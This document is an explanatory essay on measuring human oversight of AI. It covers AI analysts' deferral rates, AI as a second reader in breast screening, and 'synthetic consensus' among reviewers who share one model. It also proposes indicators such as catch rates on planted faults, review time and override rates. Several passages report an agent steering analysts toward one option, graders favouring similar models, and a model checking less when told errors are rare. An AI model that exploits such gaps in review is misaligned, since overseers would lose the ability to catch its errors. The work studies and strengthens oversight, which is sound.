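Reviewers can escalate only the cases that reach them, and AI systems increasingly decide which cases do. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, tested how three Claude models decided whether to defer to a human. The models analysed studies of whether two drug products deliver their active substance in the same way. Each study came with the results of two valid analyses, a primary one and a backup. The true difference between the products lay exactly at the limit for equivalence, so declaring them equivalent was always an error. The written instructions varied in how much freedom they gave the models, and one version added pressure from the study's sponsor.

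No model deferred when the two analyses agreed. When they disagreed, the models deferred at very different rates.

| Instructions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary analysis fixed | 2.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Expert discretion | 39% | 22% | 0% |
| Sponsor pressure | 49.5% | 14% | 1% |
| No primary analysis named | 17.5% | 80% | 99% |

When the instructions named no primary analysis, the largest model, Opus 5, deferred most often and the smallest, Haiku 4.5, least often. The order reversed under sponsor pressure, but it also reversed under expert discretion, which involved no pressure. Whether the instructions named a primary analysis therefore seems to have mattered more than pressure.

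A low deferral rate is not necessarily dangerous. The models almost never replaced a failed primary analysis with a backup that had passed, the obvious way to get the result a sponsor wanted. But a person who sees only the deferred cases cannot tell whether the model settled the others well. Their workload can also change for reasons unrelated to their judgement. If an institution that names no primary analysis replaced Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5, deferred cases would rise from 35 to 198 per 200 disagreements. Under sponsor pressure, the same replacement would cut them from 99 to 2. Anyone who tracked only how many cases the person escalated could mistake either change for a change in the person's judgement.

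Deferrals may also become rarer as developers automate more of the work. In another of Sun and colleagues' experiments, a language model proposed eight changes to an AI analyst, and a validator accepted the five that kept the estimated rate of false approvals below 5%. With these changes, the analyst deferred 12% of test studies, down from 64%. This was an improvement in that test, because the products really were equivalent and the analyst correctly approved more of them by itself. But the validator covered only the kinds of error included in its simulations, and the human reviewers would have had far fewer chances to notice any other kind.

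### Second readers and arbiters

Medicine has an established way to escalate cases that doesn't rely on anyone feeling doubt. The English breast screening programme's guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, requires two people to read every mammogram. Some centres send a case to arbitration only when the two readers disagree about recalling the woman for further tests. Others send every case that either reader wants to recall. When one person arbitrates, that person must be a third reader at consultant level with a suitable record of accuracy.

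Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, summarises a study of 805,206 women at 33 British centres. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the recall rate was 4.08%, and the programme found more cancers than single reading would have.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI replaces the second reader. The study used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and had pairs of specialists review the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. With two human readers, one centre sent 3.9% of cases to arbitration and the other 11.3%, but their final accuracy was almost the same. The rates differed largely because the first centre arbitrated only disagreements,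 while the second arbitrated every recall.

Final accuracy was no worse with AI as the second reader than with two people, and ordinary human readings fell by 46%. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the first centre and 22% at the second. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a related study, found 60% more arbitration readings. Some of the work had moved to the more senior staff who arbitrate, so an institution that adds an AI grader may need more specialists even if it needs fewer first-line reviewers.

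About 93% of the arbitrated cases in Warren and colleagues' study involved no cancer, even after more than three years of follow-up. This is expected when the disease is serious and the threshold for escalation is low, but it makes the arbiters' task hard, and they overruled some correct warnings. This was clearest for cancers that caused symptoms between screening rounds, after the original readers had cleared the mammogram. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of these cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%, so most of the AI's advantage disappeared.

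Arbiters dismissed 93 cases in which the AI had correctly recommended a recall. These dismissals were partly understandable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a known cancer location. The arbiters also rightly overruled the AI in 74% of the cases in which it recommended recalling a woman without cancer. The AI drew a box around a suspicious area but gave neither a reason nor a level of confidence, and Warren and colleagues suggest adding such details. A human reviewer's flag has the same weakness if it comes without an explanation, so an escalation should state the doubt and what evidence would settle it.

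It may also help to tell reviewers whether a person or an AI made the first judgement. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a French study in which four radiologists reviewed 220 women's mammograms after seeing marks made by a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. The second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether that reader was the AI or a radiologist, and in 13.6% when they did not. For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, since many were false alarms over harmless calcium deposits. The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

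Evaluators of AI could borrow the rule that disagreement triggers a further review. It would have helped in many of the silent-defect tasks, where people felt sure and were wrong, if a second reviewer had disagreed. But the rule works only if the two judgements are independent. If a reviewer reads the AI's grade before forming her own view, she may adopt its mistake, and then there is no disagreement to trigger a review.

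## Synthetic consensus, or agreement that comes from a shared AI source

If several reviewers adopt the same mistake from one AI, or from closely related ones, their institution sees a unanimous panel. The reviewers do agree, but this synthetic consensus is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single error can produce all of it.

### From fake crowds to shared advisers

The term "synthetic consensus" appears in research on AI-run influence campaigns from at least 2025. In the older practice of astroturfing, a campaign poses as a popular movement. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) warned that AI makes this easier, because one author can produce messages that appear to come from many people. The preprint *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) used "synthetic consensus" to describe the illusion of majority agreement that groups of AI personas create across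 separate communities.

The *Science* version of *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think and overestimate how much evidence that agreement provides, since a crowd can outperform individual experts only if its members judge independently. *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), UBC's announcement of the article, defines synthetic consensus as "the illusion that everyone agrees". *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates influence campaigns, lists the gradual building of synthetic consensus among the signs that could reveal such a campaign.

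The main danger for review panels is overestimating what agreement shows. Reviewers are real people acting in good faith, and they may agree without anyone having intended it, unlike the personas in an influence campaign, which an operator invents and coordinates. Searching for impostors would find nothing, so an institution has to ask what each reviewer read before judging.

### When agreement counts as synthetic

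Synthetic consensus can arise among reviewers who have no contact with each other, because they may all consult the same model. In groupthink, by contrast, members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve harmony, and in ordinary conformity, a person goes along with answers she can see others giving. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that participants in Solomon Asch's experiments conformed in about 32% of the critical trials when they faced a unanimous wrong majority. Groupthink and conformity both require contact between reviewers, so an institution can reduce them by collecting verdicts separately, but this doesn't prevent synthetic consensus.

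Suppose they do, and all five reach the right answer. It still makes sense to call their verdict synthetic, because the institution doesn't yet know that the verdict is correct and has to decide how much their agreement should reassure it.

Suppose the question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and the model is right 90% of the time. If all five experts copy the model, their shared answer has a 90% chance of being right, the same as if only one had copied it. If they had instead judged independently, each with 80% accuracy, a unanimous answer would be right 99.9% of the time.

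Experts can also consult the model and check its answer. Suppose each expert accepts all of its right answers and independently catches half of its wrong ones. An answer that all five experts accept has a 99.7% chance of being right. If they all make the same check and so catch the same errors, the chance is about 95%.

Agreement among experts who used the same model is synthetic if they would also have agreed on a wrong answer had the model given it. Five experts who each check the model's answer carefully can therefore reach an honest consensus, even though they share a source. If all five simply copy the answer, their consensus is synthetic even when it is correct. A single correct verdict can't distinguish checking from copying, so an institution has to observe the experts on cases where the model is wrong.

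### Counting the judgements in a panel

A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of judges who share errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number of judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The group counts as n judges if r is 0, when their errors are independent, and as one judge if r is 1, when they all err on the same items.

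The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent judgements of equal quality divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors are correlated, the resulting variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1) × r. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance.

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.8 independent judges. Doubling the panel to 18 raises that figure to just 1.9, and no panel with this correlation can exceed 2. Halving the correlation to 0.25 makes the original nine count as 3, so an institution gains more from judges who err differently than from extra judges.

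The correlation, r, must be calculated from the judges' errors rather than from how often they agree, because two excellent judges are nearly always right and so will nearly always agree. Calculating r therefore requires a ground truth to identify the errors.

Errors can become correlated when separate models make the same mistakes, when several people adopt one model's mistakes, or when one person's framing leads separate models to the same wrong answer.

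### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for nine independent judges with the same error rates.

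All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. With independent judges, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Using models from different companies barely lowered the correlation, which was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

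Kohli treats the most common human label as the right answer, so models that share a defensible minority reading of an ambiguous pair would all count as wrong, which inflates the correlation. But this can't explain most of the result, because the nine models still counted as only 2.67 independent judgements on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. The comparison with humans is less secure. Kohli estimates that a human panel would count as four to six independent judgements, based on ten labels drawn at random for each pair. Because this method doesn't follow individual people across pairs, the estimate omits any habits of judgement that particular people share.

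One might hope that models would share fewer errors as they improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the opposite. Their measure builds on a simpler one that compares agreement with what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the observed figure is 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Goel and colleagues' full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even in comparisons limited to models from different developers.

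Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. They found that the graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). One likely reason is that a grader that shares another model's misconception will mark the resulting wrong answer as right.

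These results are correlations among models that are now old, but other studies have found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap in errors among more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Some wrong options may be tempting to anyone, so shared training need not explain all of this overlap.

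Models also converge when they write freely. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 60 conference papers. Text similarity between reviews of the same paper averaged 0.882 for AI reviews and 0.811 for human reviews. AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Text similarity partly reflects style, but the difference was larger when the researchers compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions.

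*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that criticisms from two different AI models matched in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for criticisms from two different human reviewers. Neither study shows that the shared AI views were mistaken. Several models may make the same criticism because it is right.

### When a check fails together with the work it checks

The effective number describes a whole panel, but an institution may also want to know about one pair, such as a model that writes an analysis and the reviewer who checks it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, proposes a measure for this:

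coincident-failure ratio = observed rate of joint failure / (first failure rate × second failure rate)

Suppose a model puts a flaw in 10% of its programs, and a reviewer misses 20% of flaws that someone else has planted. If their failures were independent, 2% of programs would contain a flaw that she missed. If the observed figure is 6%, the ratio of observed to expected is 3, and she is missing 60% of the model's flaws.

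The ratio can exceed 1 even if the reviewer didn't rely on the model, because some programs are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the programs are hard. The model makes flaws in 18% of the hard programs and 2% of the easy ones, while the reviewer misses 36% of flaws in hard programs and 4% in easy ones. The overall rates are still 10% and 20%, but joint failures rise to 3.3% and the ratio to 1.6, although neither has influenced the other. Ghanem cites a classic experiment in which people independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed together more often than independence would predict. To isolate the AI's influence, an institution would need to compare the ratios of reviewers who used it with those of reviewers who didn't.

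The ratio also has a ceiling. In the example, joint failures can't exceed the 10% of programs that have a flaw, so the ratio can't exceed 5. For a reviewer who misses half of all planted flaws, the ceiling is 2, so a careless reviewer may get a better ratio than a careful one. The ratio is also imprecise in small samples. Six joint failures in 100 programs would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to the maximum.

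Ghanem mainly argues that independence is a property of a pair of judges and can't be inferred from an organisation chart. A standard for software verification requires the verifier to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still license the same model. Models from different vendors may also share training data. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether related models fail together when they build, defend and attack the same software.

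Adding a different kind of check to a panel of AI judges may help more than adding another model. Yang Shu's *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), as described in elmerdata's *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, added an external check, such as running a test suite. The panel's effective number fell by only 0.04, but accuracy rose by 10.4 to 23.3 percentage points on cases where the judges were split. The effective number can therefore fail to reflect a large improvement. Accuracy did not improve on the other cases, presumably because one additional signal could not overturn a clear majority. If so, the external check did not correct unanimous errors, which are the kind that synthetic consensus produces.

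### Several people who consult one model

A model's errors can also spread through the people who use it. Suppose five evaluators each adopt a model's verdict in a random half of cases and otherwise judge independently, with the same accuracy as the model. The correlation between any two evaluators' errors is then 0.25, the chance that both adopted the verdict, and the five judgements are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. If the evaluators adopt the verdict in 80% of cases, the correlation rises to 0.64 and the five are equivalent to 1.4.

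Analysts in the farming trial sided with their agent on 86% of analytical decisions, so adoption can be that common, at least when several answers are defensible. Real evaluators probably don't defer at random. If they defer mostly on hard cases, a panel will have the fewest independent judgements on those cases, which is where it needs them most.

An institution can test for synthetic consensus without knowing the right answers. Gans (2026) suggests in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* that journals randomly choose which reviewers receive an AI's assessment, then compare how much reviewers disagree with each other in the groups with and without it. If those who receive it disagree much less, the AI is probably making their judgements more alike. However, it might be doing so by correcting their mistakes, which can only be checked against the right answers.

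Withholding the AI's assessment until reviewers have submitted their own reports doesn't guarantee independence either. Gans points out that reviewers may change what they investigate if they know in advance which issues the AI will check. They might all leave those issues to the AI, and then nobody would notice what it missed.

### One person who consults several models

Suppose a reviewer suspects that a tested model deleted a log file only to tidy up. She asks three models, "Wasn't this just routine cleaning?", and all three say yes. Her leading question could have produced all three answers, though she may count them as separate confirmations. This fits the definition of synthetic consensus only loosely, because the shared source is a person rather than an AI.

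Direct evidence is limited. A 2026 workshop paper at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, covers 17 cases of models converging on a person's framing, which illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is. Models can also agree because they share training or because the answer is right, so a convincing test would ask them the same questions in neutral and opposite wordings. The reviewer could do this herself by asking whether the deletion looked like concealment. If all three models answer yes again, their agreement came from her wording.

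Experiments on conformity among models provide indirect support. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models move towards an answer when a prompt reports that others gave it. The effect grew as the number of others rose to five, then changed little. Models moved considerably towards answers close in meaning to their own, but almost never towards distant ones. A reviewer who shows each model the previous model's answer may therefore create agreement that the models would not have reached independently, especially in borderline cases.

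### How people respond when several AIs agree

People also seem to find agreement among AIs persuasive, even when it carries no information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that combined different types of data, and could see what it had concluded from each type. The advice was right 75% of the time whether these conclusions agreed or conflicted, but participants followed it more often when they agreed. Participants may have been following the majority, though the study could not confirm this. In everyday life, agreement between sources is often a sign that they are right, so participants may have relied on it out of a normally sensible habit.

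Following a consensus among AIs can also improve accuracy. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from three AIs on three tasks. When the AIs agreed, people switched to the AIs' answer more often on every task, which the study interprets as conformity and overreliance. But relying on the consensus made people more accurate on two of the tasks, the ones about reoffending and dating.

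The effect of adding more AIs is less predictable when people discuss opinions. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five AI agents, and felt more pressure to align with the majority when there were several agents. *When AI Talks in Groups*, NUS's account of the study, reports that five agents that disagreed with a participant were less persuasive than three. The researchers attribute this to reactance, the tendency to push back when one feels pressured.

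*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) distinguishes going along with a group from changing one's mind. Each of the 127 participants talked with three agents. Opinions changed most when all three agents opposed the participant, but dissent from a single agent could lead to something closer to a real change of belief. A reviewer who gives in to unanimous AI grades may therefore still doubt them.

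None of these experiments tested professionals who evaluate AI systems or established whether several AIs influence people more than several humans would. *The Conformity Effects of AI-Generated Advice on Individual Choice* (Kitadai and Nakamoto, 2026) describes a registered trial that could help answer the second question. Its participants judge images that AI systems tend to misread, then receive advice from one human, several humans, one AI or several AIs.

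### A score for independence, reliability and grounding

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes combining independence with two other qualities in a single score:

evaluator strength = (independence × reliability × grounding)^(1/3)

Each quality is rated from 0 to 1. Independence is how separate the evaluator is from whatever produced the work. Reliability is how stable and auditable the results would be if the evaluation were repeated. Grounding is how much the evaluation depends on something outside the text, such as an experiment or a proof checker. Li's "evaluator" can be a person, a test, or a piece of software.

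Combining reliability, grounding and independence with a geometric mean prevents high scores on two of them from hiding a low score on the third. A reviewer who scores 0.9 for reliability and grounding but 0.1 for independence gets 0.43, whereas a simple average would give her 0.63. This suits cases of borrowed judgement, because a reviewer who consistently copies a model adds little to the model's own judgement.

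The score is only a proposal. Li uses it with invented inputs to simulate different approaches to AI-assisted research, and describes the results as illustrative. There is no tested procedure for rating a person's independence or grounding, and no evidence that people with higher scores catch more errors.

The score would also miss many cases of synthetic consensus, because it measures independence from the producer of the work and not from other evaluators. Suppose five reviewers assess an OpenAI model after reading the same appraisal by an Anthropic model. Each might score well for independence from the tested model, even though the panel provides little more than one independent judgement. An institution would also need to measure how correlated the reviewers' errors are.

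### Resistance and stubbornness

Someone who resists synthetic consensus gives little extra weight to repeated opinions from one source, but still changes her mind when independent evidence arrives. Suppose three reviewers start with no view on whether a transcript contains rule-breaking, and every source they consult is right 80% of the time. The table shows how confident each reviewer should become, given how she treats agreement, when all the sources report rule-breaking.

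| Evidence of rule-breaking | Discounts copies | Counts every opinion | Ignores everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI verdict | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| The same verdict from three copies of that AI | 80% | 98% | 50% |
| Three independent verdicts | 98% | 98% | 50% |

Only the first reviewer responds to where the agreement comes from. The stubborn reviewer also resists the three copies, so she would get full marks on a test that used only copies. An institution also has to include independent evidence in its test and check that reviewers respond to it.

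A test should also include both right and wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* takes the cases where a person first disagreed with the AI and calculates separately how often they accepted its answer when it was right and when it was wrong. A reviewer who rejects 80% of wrong advice and accepts 70% of right advice is distinguishing between them, while one who rejects 80% of both is resisting advice whether or not it is right. Counting only how often reviewers disagree with a panel would reward this indiscriminate disagreement.

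In ordinary work, a reviewer might resist synthetic consensus by asking colleagues which tools they used, noticing the same unusual phrase in two reports, or requesting a test that doesn't rely on the model. A realistic exercise would leave such clues for her to find. If the exercise labelled three verdicts as copies, it would only show whether she can discount a common source once someone has pointed it out.

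Agreement between related models is usually still some evidence, because the models don't make exactly the same mistakes. At the average correlation Kohli measured, three models count as about 1.7 independent judgements. A reviewer who ignored the second and third models would lose some information, though much less than two independent verdicts would add.

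## The indicators proposed and what each can show

Researchers can test calibration, escalation and resistance to synthetic consensus separately, but no published scheme appears to combine all three for the people who review AI. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, come closest. They warn of "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves, and of "fictional" human oversight. They would check for the latter through the quality of overrides, escalation rates and reports of near misses. Their paper is a perspective piece without experiments, and it treats the loss of diverse views as a problem of the wider information environment rather than of a panel whose members share one AI source.

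*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) addresses both independence and calibration. It advises doctors not to count repeated agreement among AI agents as a second opinion, and to treat unresolved conflicts between agents as a sign of uncertainty. But it assesses the agents, not the doctors who read their output.

In *Metacognitive Readiness as a Missing Variable in AI Governance*, the cognitive scientist Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud proposes qualification criteria for people who supervise AI. The criteria cover calibration, resistance to automation bias and the ability to detect errors, but her brief does not include a test. She points out that the EU's AI Act requires supervisors to have the "necessary competence" without defining it.

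Other proposals are more general. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) asks whether overseers who say they are 90% confident are right 90% of the time, and ranks calibration among the most neglected properties in AI governance. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes that organisations either measure how often human review succeeds or state openly that their figure is an assumption.

The most concrete list is in Ghanem's article on software security, which sets out the conditions for effective human review and an indicator for each. Some indicators describe the institution, such as its reporting lines and its drills for halting a system. Those that describe the reviewer are the share of planted faults caught, review time, the share of decisions in which the reviewer recorded a judgement before seeing the machine's, and the rates at which the reviewer disagreed with the machine and overrode it. Ghanem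 tested none of these indicators. That is common in this field, since *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, finds that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms mostly use simulated conditions.

### Catch rate on planted faults

A *seeded fault* is a known error planted in the material under review to test whether the reviewer finds it. Ghanem has two uses for them. In periodic tests without AI, they measure competence, meaning whether reviewers can still do the task. When planted in everyday work, they show whether reviewers are still checking, which depends on their condition. A reviewer who finds 80% of faults without AI but 55% in her ordinary queue still has the skill, so retraining her would not solve the problem. The log should also include her false alarms on matched items without a fault.

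Other industries already run such tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US Transportation Security Administration adds fake weapons to airport screeners' X-ray images. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the tester but not to the laboratory. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures in the records of AI agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

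Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that neither the monitors nor the reviewers catch. This share can be low even when human review is poor. Suppose the monitors catch 90 of 100 flaws and the reviewers find two of the other ten. Only 8% of flaws escape, but the reviewers missed 80% of those left to them. If no reviewer opened the files containing the eight missed flaws, the misses result from how the company selects files for review and don't measure its reviewers' judgement.

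The choice of faults also affects the score. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An evaluation report can also have gaps, such as a kind of test that nobody ran, and a reviewer who is good at spotting wrong numbers may miss them. Litvak doesn't know how closely his errors resemble those in real papers, and most institutions that plant faults will have the same problem.

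How many errors a reviewer catches also depends on how hard they are to find. The experts who checked an AI's scores for teaching videos caught the largest errors almost twice as often as the smallest. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers agreed more on which papers were difficult overall than on which planted errors they caught, so the choice of document probably affects the results too. To compare reviewers fairly, or one reviewer over time, an institution could draw errors and documents at random from a common pool.

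Reviewers may learn to recognise planted faults, or look harder when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests probably overstate how many faults reviewers find in real work. Ghanem recommends keeping the faults secret and replacing them regularly, and an institution could also reuse real errors that it discovered late. Even an inflated score can be useful if it is low, because reviewers who find only half of the faults when they suspect a test probably find no more than half in ordinary work, but a score of 95% is hard to interpret.

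Telling people how common errors are may also change how they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up lines in companies' financial statements to verify a draft. When the true error rate was 30% but the model was told 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. People may react differently, but an institution that wants to know how they normally check should be careful what it tells them about error rates.

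Planting faults also means reviewers see more errors. If 1% of outputs are naturally wrong and the institution plants faults in another 5%, reviewers see errors about six times as often. This may keep them alert, which is partly why Ghanem recommends planting faults, but their catch rate might fall again once the planting stops. Someone also has to remove every planted fault that reviewers miss, because a backdoor left in working code could be exploited.

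Pistillo and colleagues would extend the method to major decisions by planting flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many of them people override. For example, an agent might recommend deploying a model after skipping a required safety test. The institution can score people's answers only if the proposals are clearly wrong, so the test would miss the kind of influence found in the farming trial, where an agent steered analysts toward one of two defensible options.

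### How many faults a test needs

If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted faults, her catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. If her true rate then fell to 70%, a second test with 20 faults would have at most about a one in ten chance of showing a significant decline. Her score would have to drop from 16 to 9 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

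Each round would need about 290 planted faults to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share she catches. If these made up 5% of her items, she would have to review 5,800 items per round. At eight minutes each, that is more than four months of full-time work, and her condition may have changed again by then.

A small test, with roughly 25 faults per round, can still detect a fall from 80% to 40%. An institution can also pool results. Fifteen reviewers with 20 faults each provide 300, enough to detect a ten-point fall across the group if the reviewers don't differ too much. A test of realistic size is therefore much better for monitoring a team than for judging one of its members.

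### Review time against the time available

Ghanem compares reviewers' median time per item with the time available for the decision, and tracks the length of the queue. The evaluator who read 300 transcripts in a week had about eight minutes for each if she worked 40 hours and did nothing else. If a competent reading takes 15 minutes, she could properly read only 160. Someone checking the log can see this before she makes a mistake, without knowing which transcripts contain errors.

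*Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives an extreme example of reviews that were too short. Officers in an armed conflict reportedly approved an AI system's targeting outputs in as little as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Less extreme times are harder to interpret. A short review may reflect skill or carelessness, and the behavioural score in the bookkeeping study could not distinguish the two. A long recorded time may only mean that the reviewer left the file open during lunch. A reviewer with a median time of eight minutes may also be approving nearly half of the files at a glance.

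We can also learn little from time unless we know what the reviewer could see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves an AI agent's general plan can't catch a mistake in one of its commands, and someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. It recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, mental load and recovery from errors as well as time.

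When reviewers have too little time, Ghanem would let the machine take reversible actions within preset limits and have people audit a sample. He predicts that, at high volume, this will catch more errors than having people approve every action. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong. If she approves each one, she has 29 seconds per action. If she instead spends five minutes on each of 96 randomly chosen actions and catches 80% of the errors among them, she finds about four of the 50. She would find as many by approving every action if she caught just 8% of the errors. The audit is clearly better only if the errors it uncovers lead people to correct others of the same kind, or if hurried approval catches almost nothing.

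### Judgements recorded before the AI's verdict

The next indicator is the share of decisions in which the reviewer recorded her own judgement before seeing the machine's. If the system stores the times when she enters her judgement and when she is shown the machine's, an institution can calculate this share without knowing the right answers. A low share means that many of her verdicts may repeat the machine's. Ghanem predicts that a reviewer's errors will overlap more with the machine's when she sees its verdict first, and says that his prediction fails if the order makes no measurable difference. Nobody has yet tested this prediction with his coincident-failure ratio.

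A high share doesn't prove independence, because a busy reviewer can type "fine" into the box and wait for the AI's answer, or consult another model first. Recording a judgement also takes time. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes grading examples before seeing any machine score as safer, because this removes anchoring, but very slow and tedious. An institution could reduce the burden by requiring a prior judgement on a random tenth of the items. Reviewers shouldn't know in advance which items these are, or they may take more care with them.

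Once reviewers record prior judgements, the institution can calculate how often they disagree with the machine. For a question with two possible answers, the expected rate when their errors are independent is:

expected disagreement = a × (1 − b) + b × (1 − a)

Here a is the machine's accuracy and b is the reviewer's accuracy alone. If the machine is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 90%, they should disagree on 14% of items. A rate near zero would suggest that she is copying another source or making the same errors as the machine. But the rate can also fall because the machine improves. If its accuracy rises to 99%, expected disagreement drops to about 11% even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

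Comparing disagreements with overrides is more informative. On 1,000 items, this reviewer would initially disagree with the machine on 140 and be right on 45 of them. If she overrides only 20, she has abandoned at least 25 correct judgements. These are negative consultations, and the institution can estimate their minimum number from overall accuracy rates without checking each item. The estimate depends on how accurate those rates are, and it assumes that her errors and the machine's are independent. If some items are hard for both, she will be right in fewer of the disagreements.

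Errors that the reviewer and the machine share are easy to miss because they produce no disagreement to draw attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends auditing a sample of agreements and requiring a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Kasneci and Kasneci want operators to justify decisions in their own words. In the farming trial, however, most analysts gave reasons that the agent had supplied, so an auditor will learn more by checking the underlying evidence than by reading only the explanation.

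### Overrides and the machine's error rate

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. Institutions can log it easily, but need to compare it with the AI's error rate. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 5% of them are wrong, and the reviewer overrides 1%. Even if all ten overrides corrected real errors, 40 of the 50 errors passed review.

errors passed ≥ wrong outputs − overridden outputs

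This minimum can be calculated without knowing which outputs were wrong. However, an override rate equal to the error rate does not guarantee good review, as three hypothetical reviewers of the same 1,000 outputs show.

| Reviewer | Outputs overridden | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Gus | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Hana | 200 | 45 | 155 | 5 |

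Gus overrides exactly 5% of outputs, but he misses as many errors as Fay and overrides 40 correct outputs. Hana catches 35 more errors than Fay but rejects 155 correct outputs. Her review is better than Fay's only if missing an error is more than about 4.4 times as bad as rejecting a correct output.

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends also reviewing individual cases. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) lists blanket trust, indiscriminate rejection, and checking only whether an output is plausible as failures. A reviewer who checks only for plausibility could still have a respectable override rate by correcting obvious slips while passing every convincing error.

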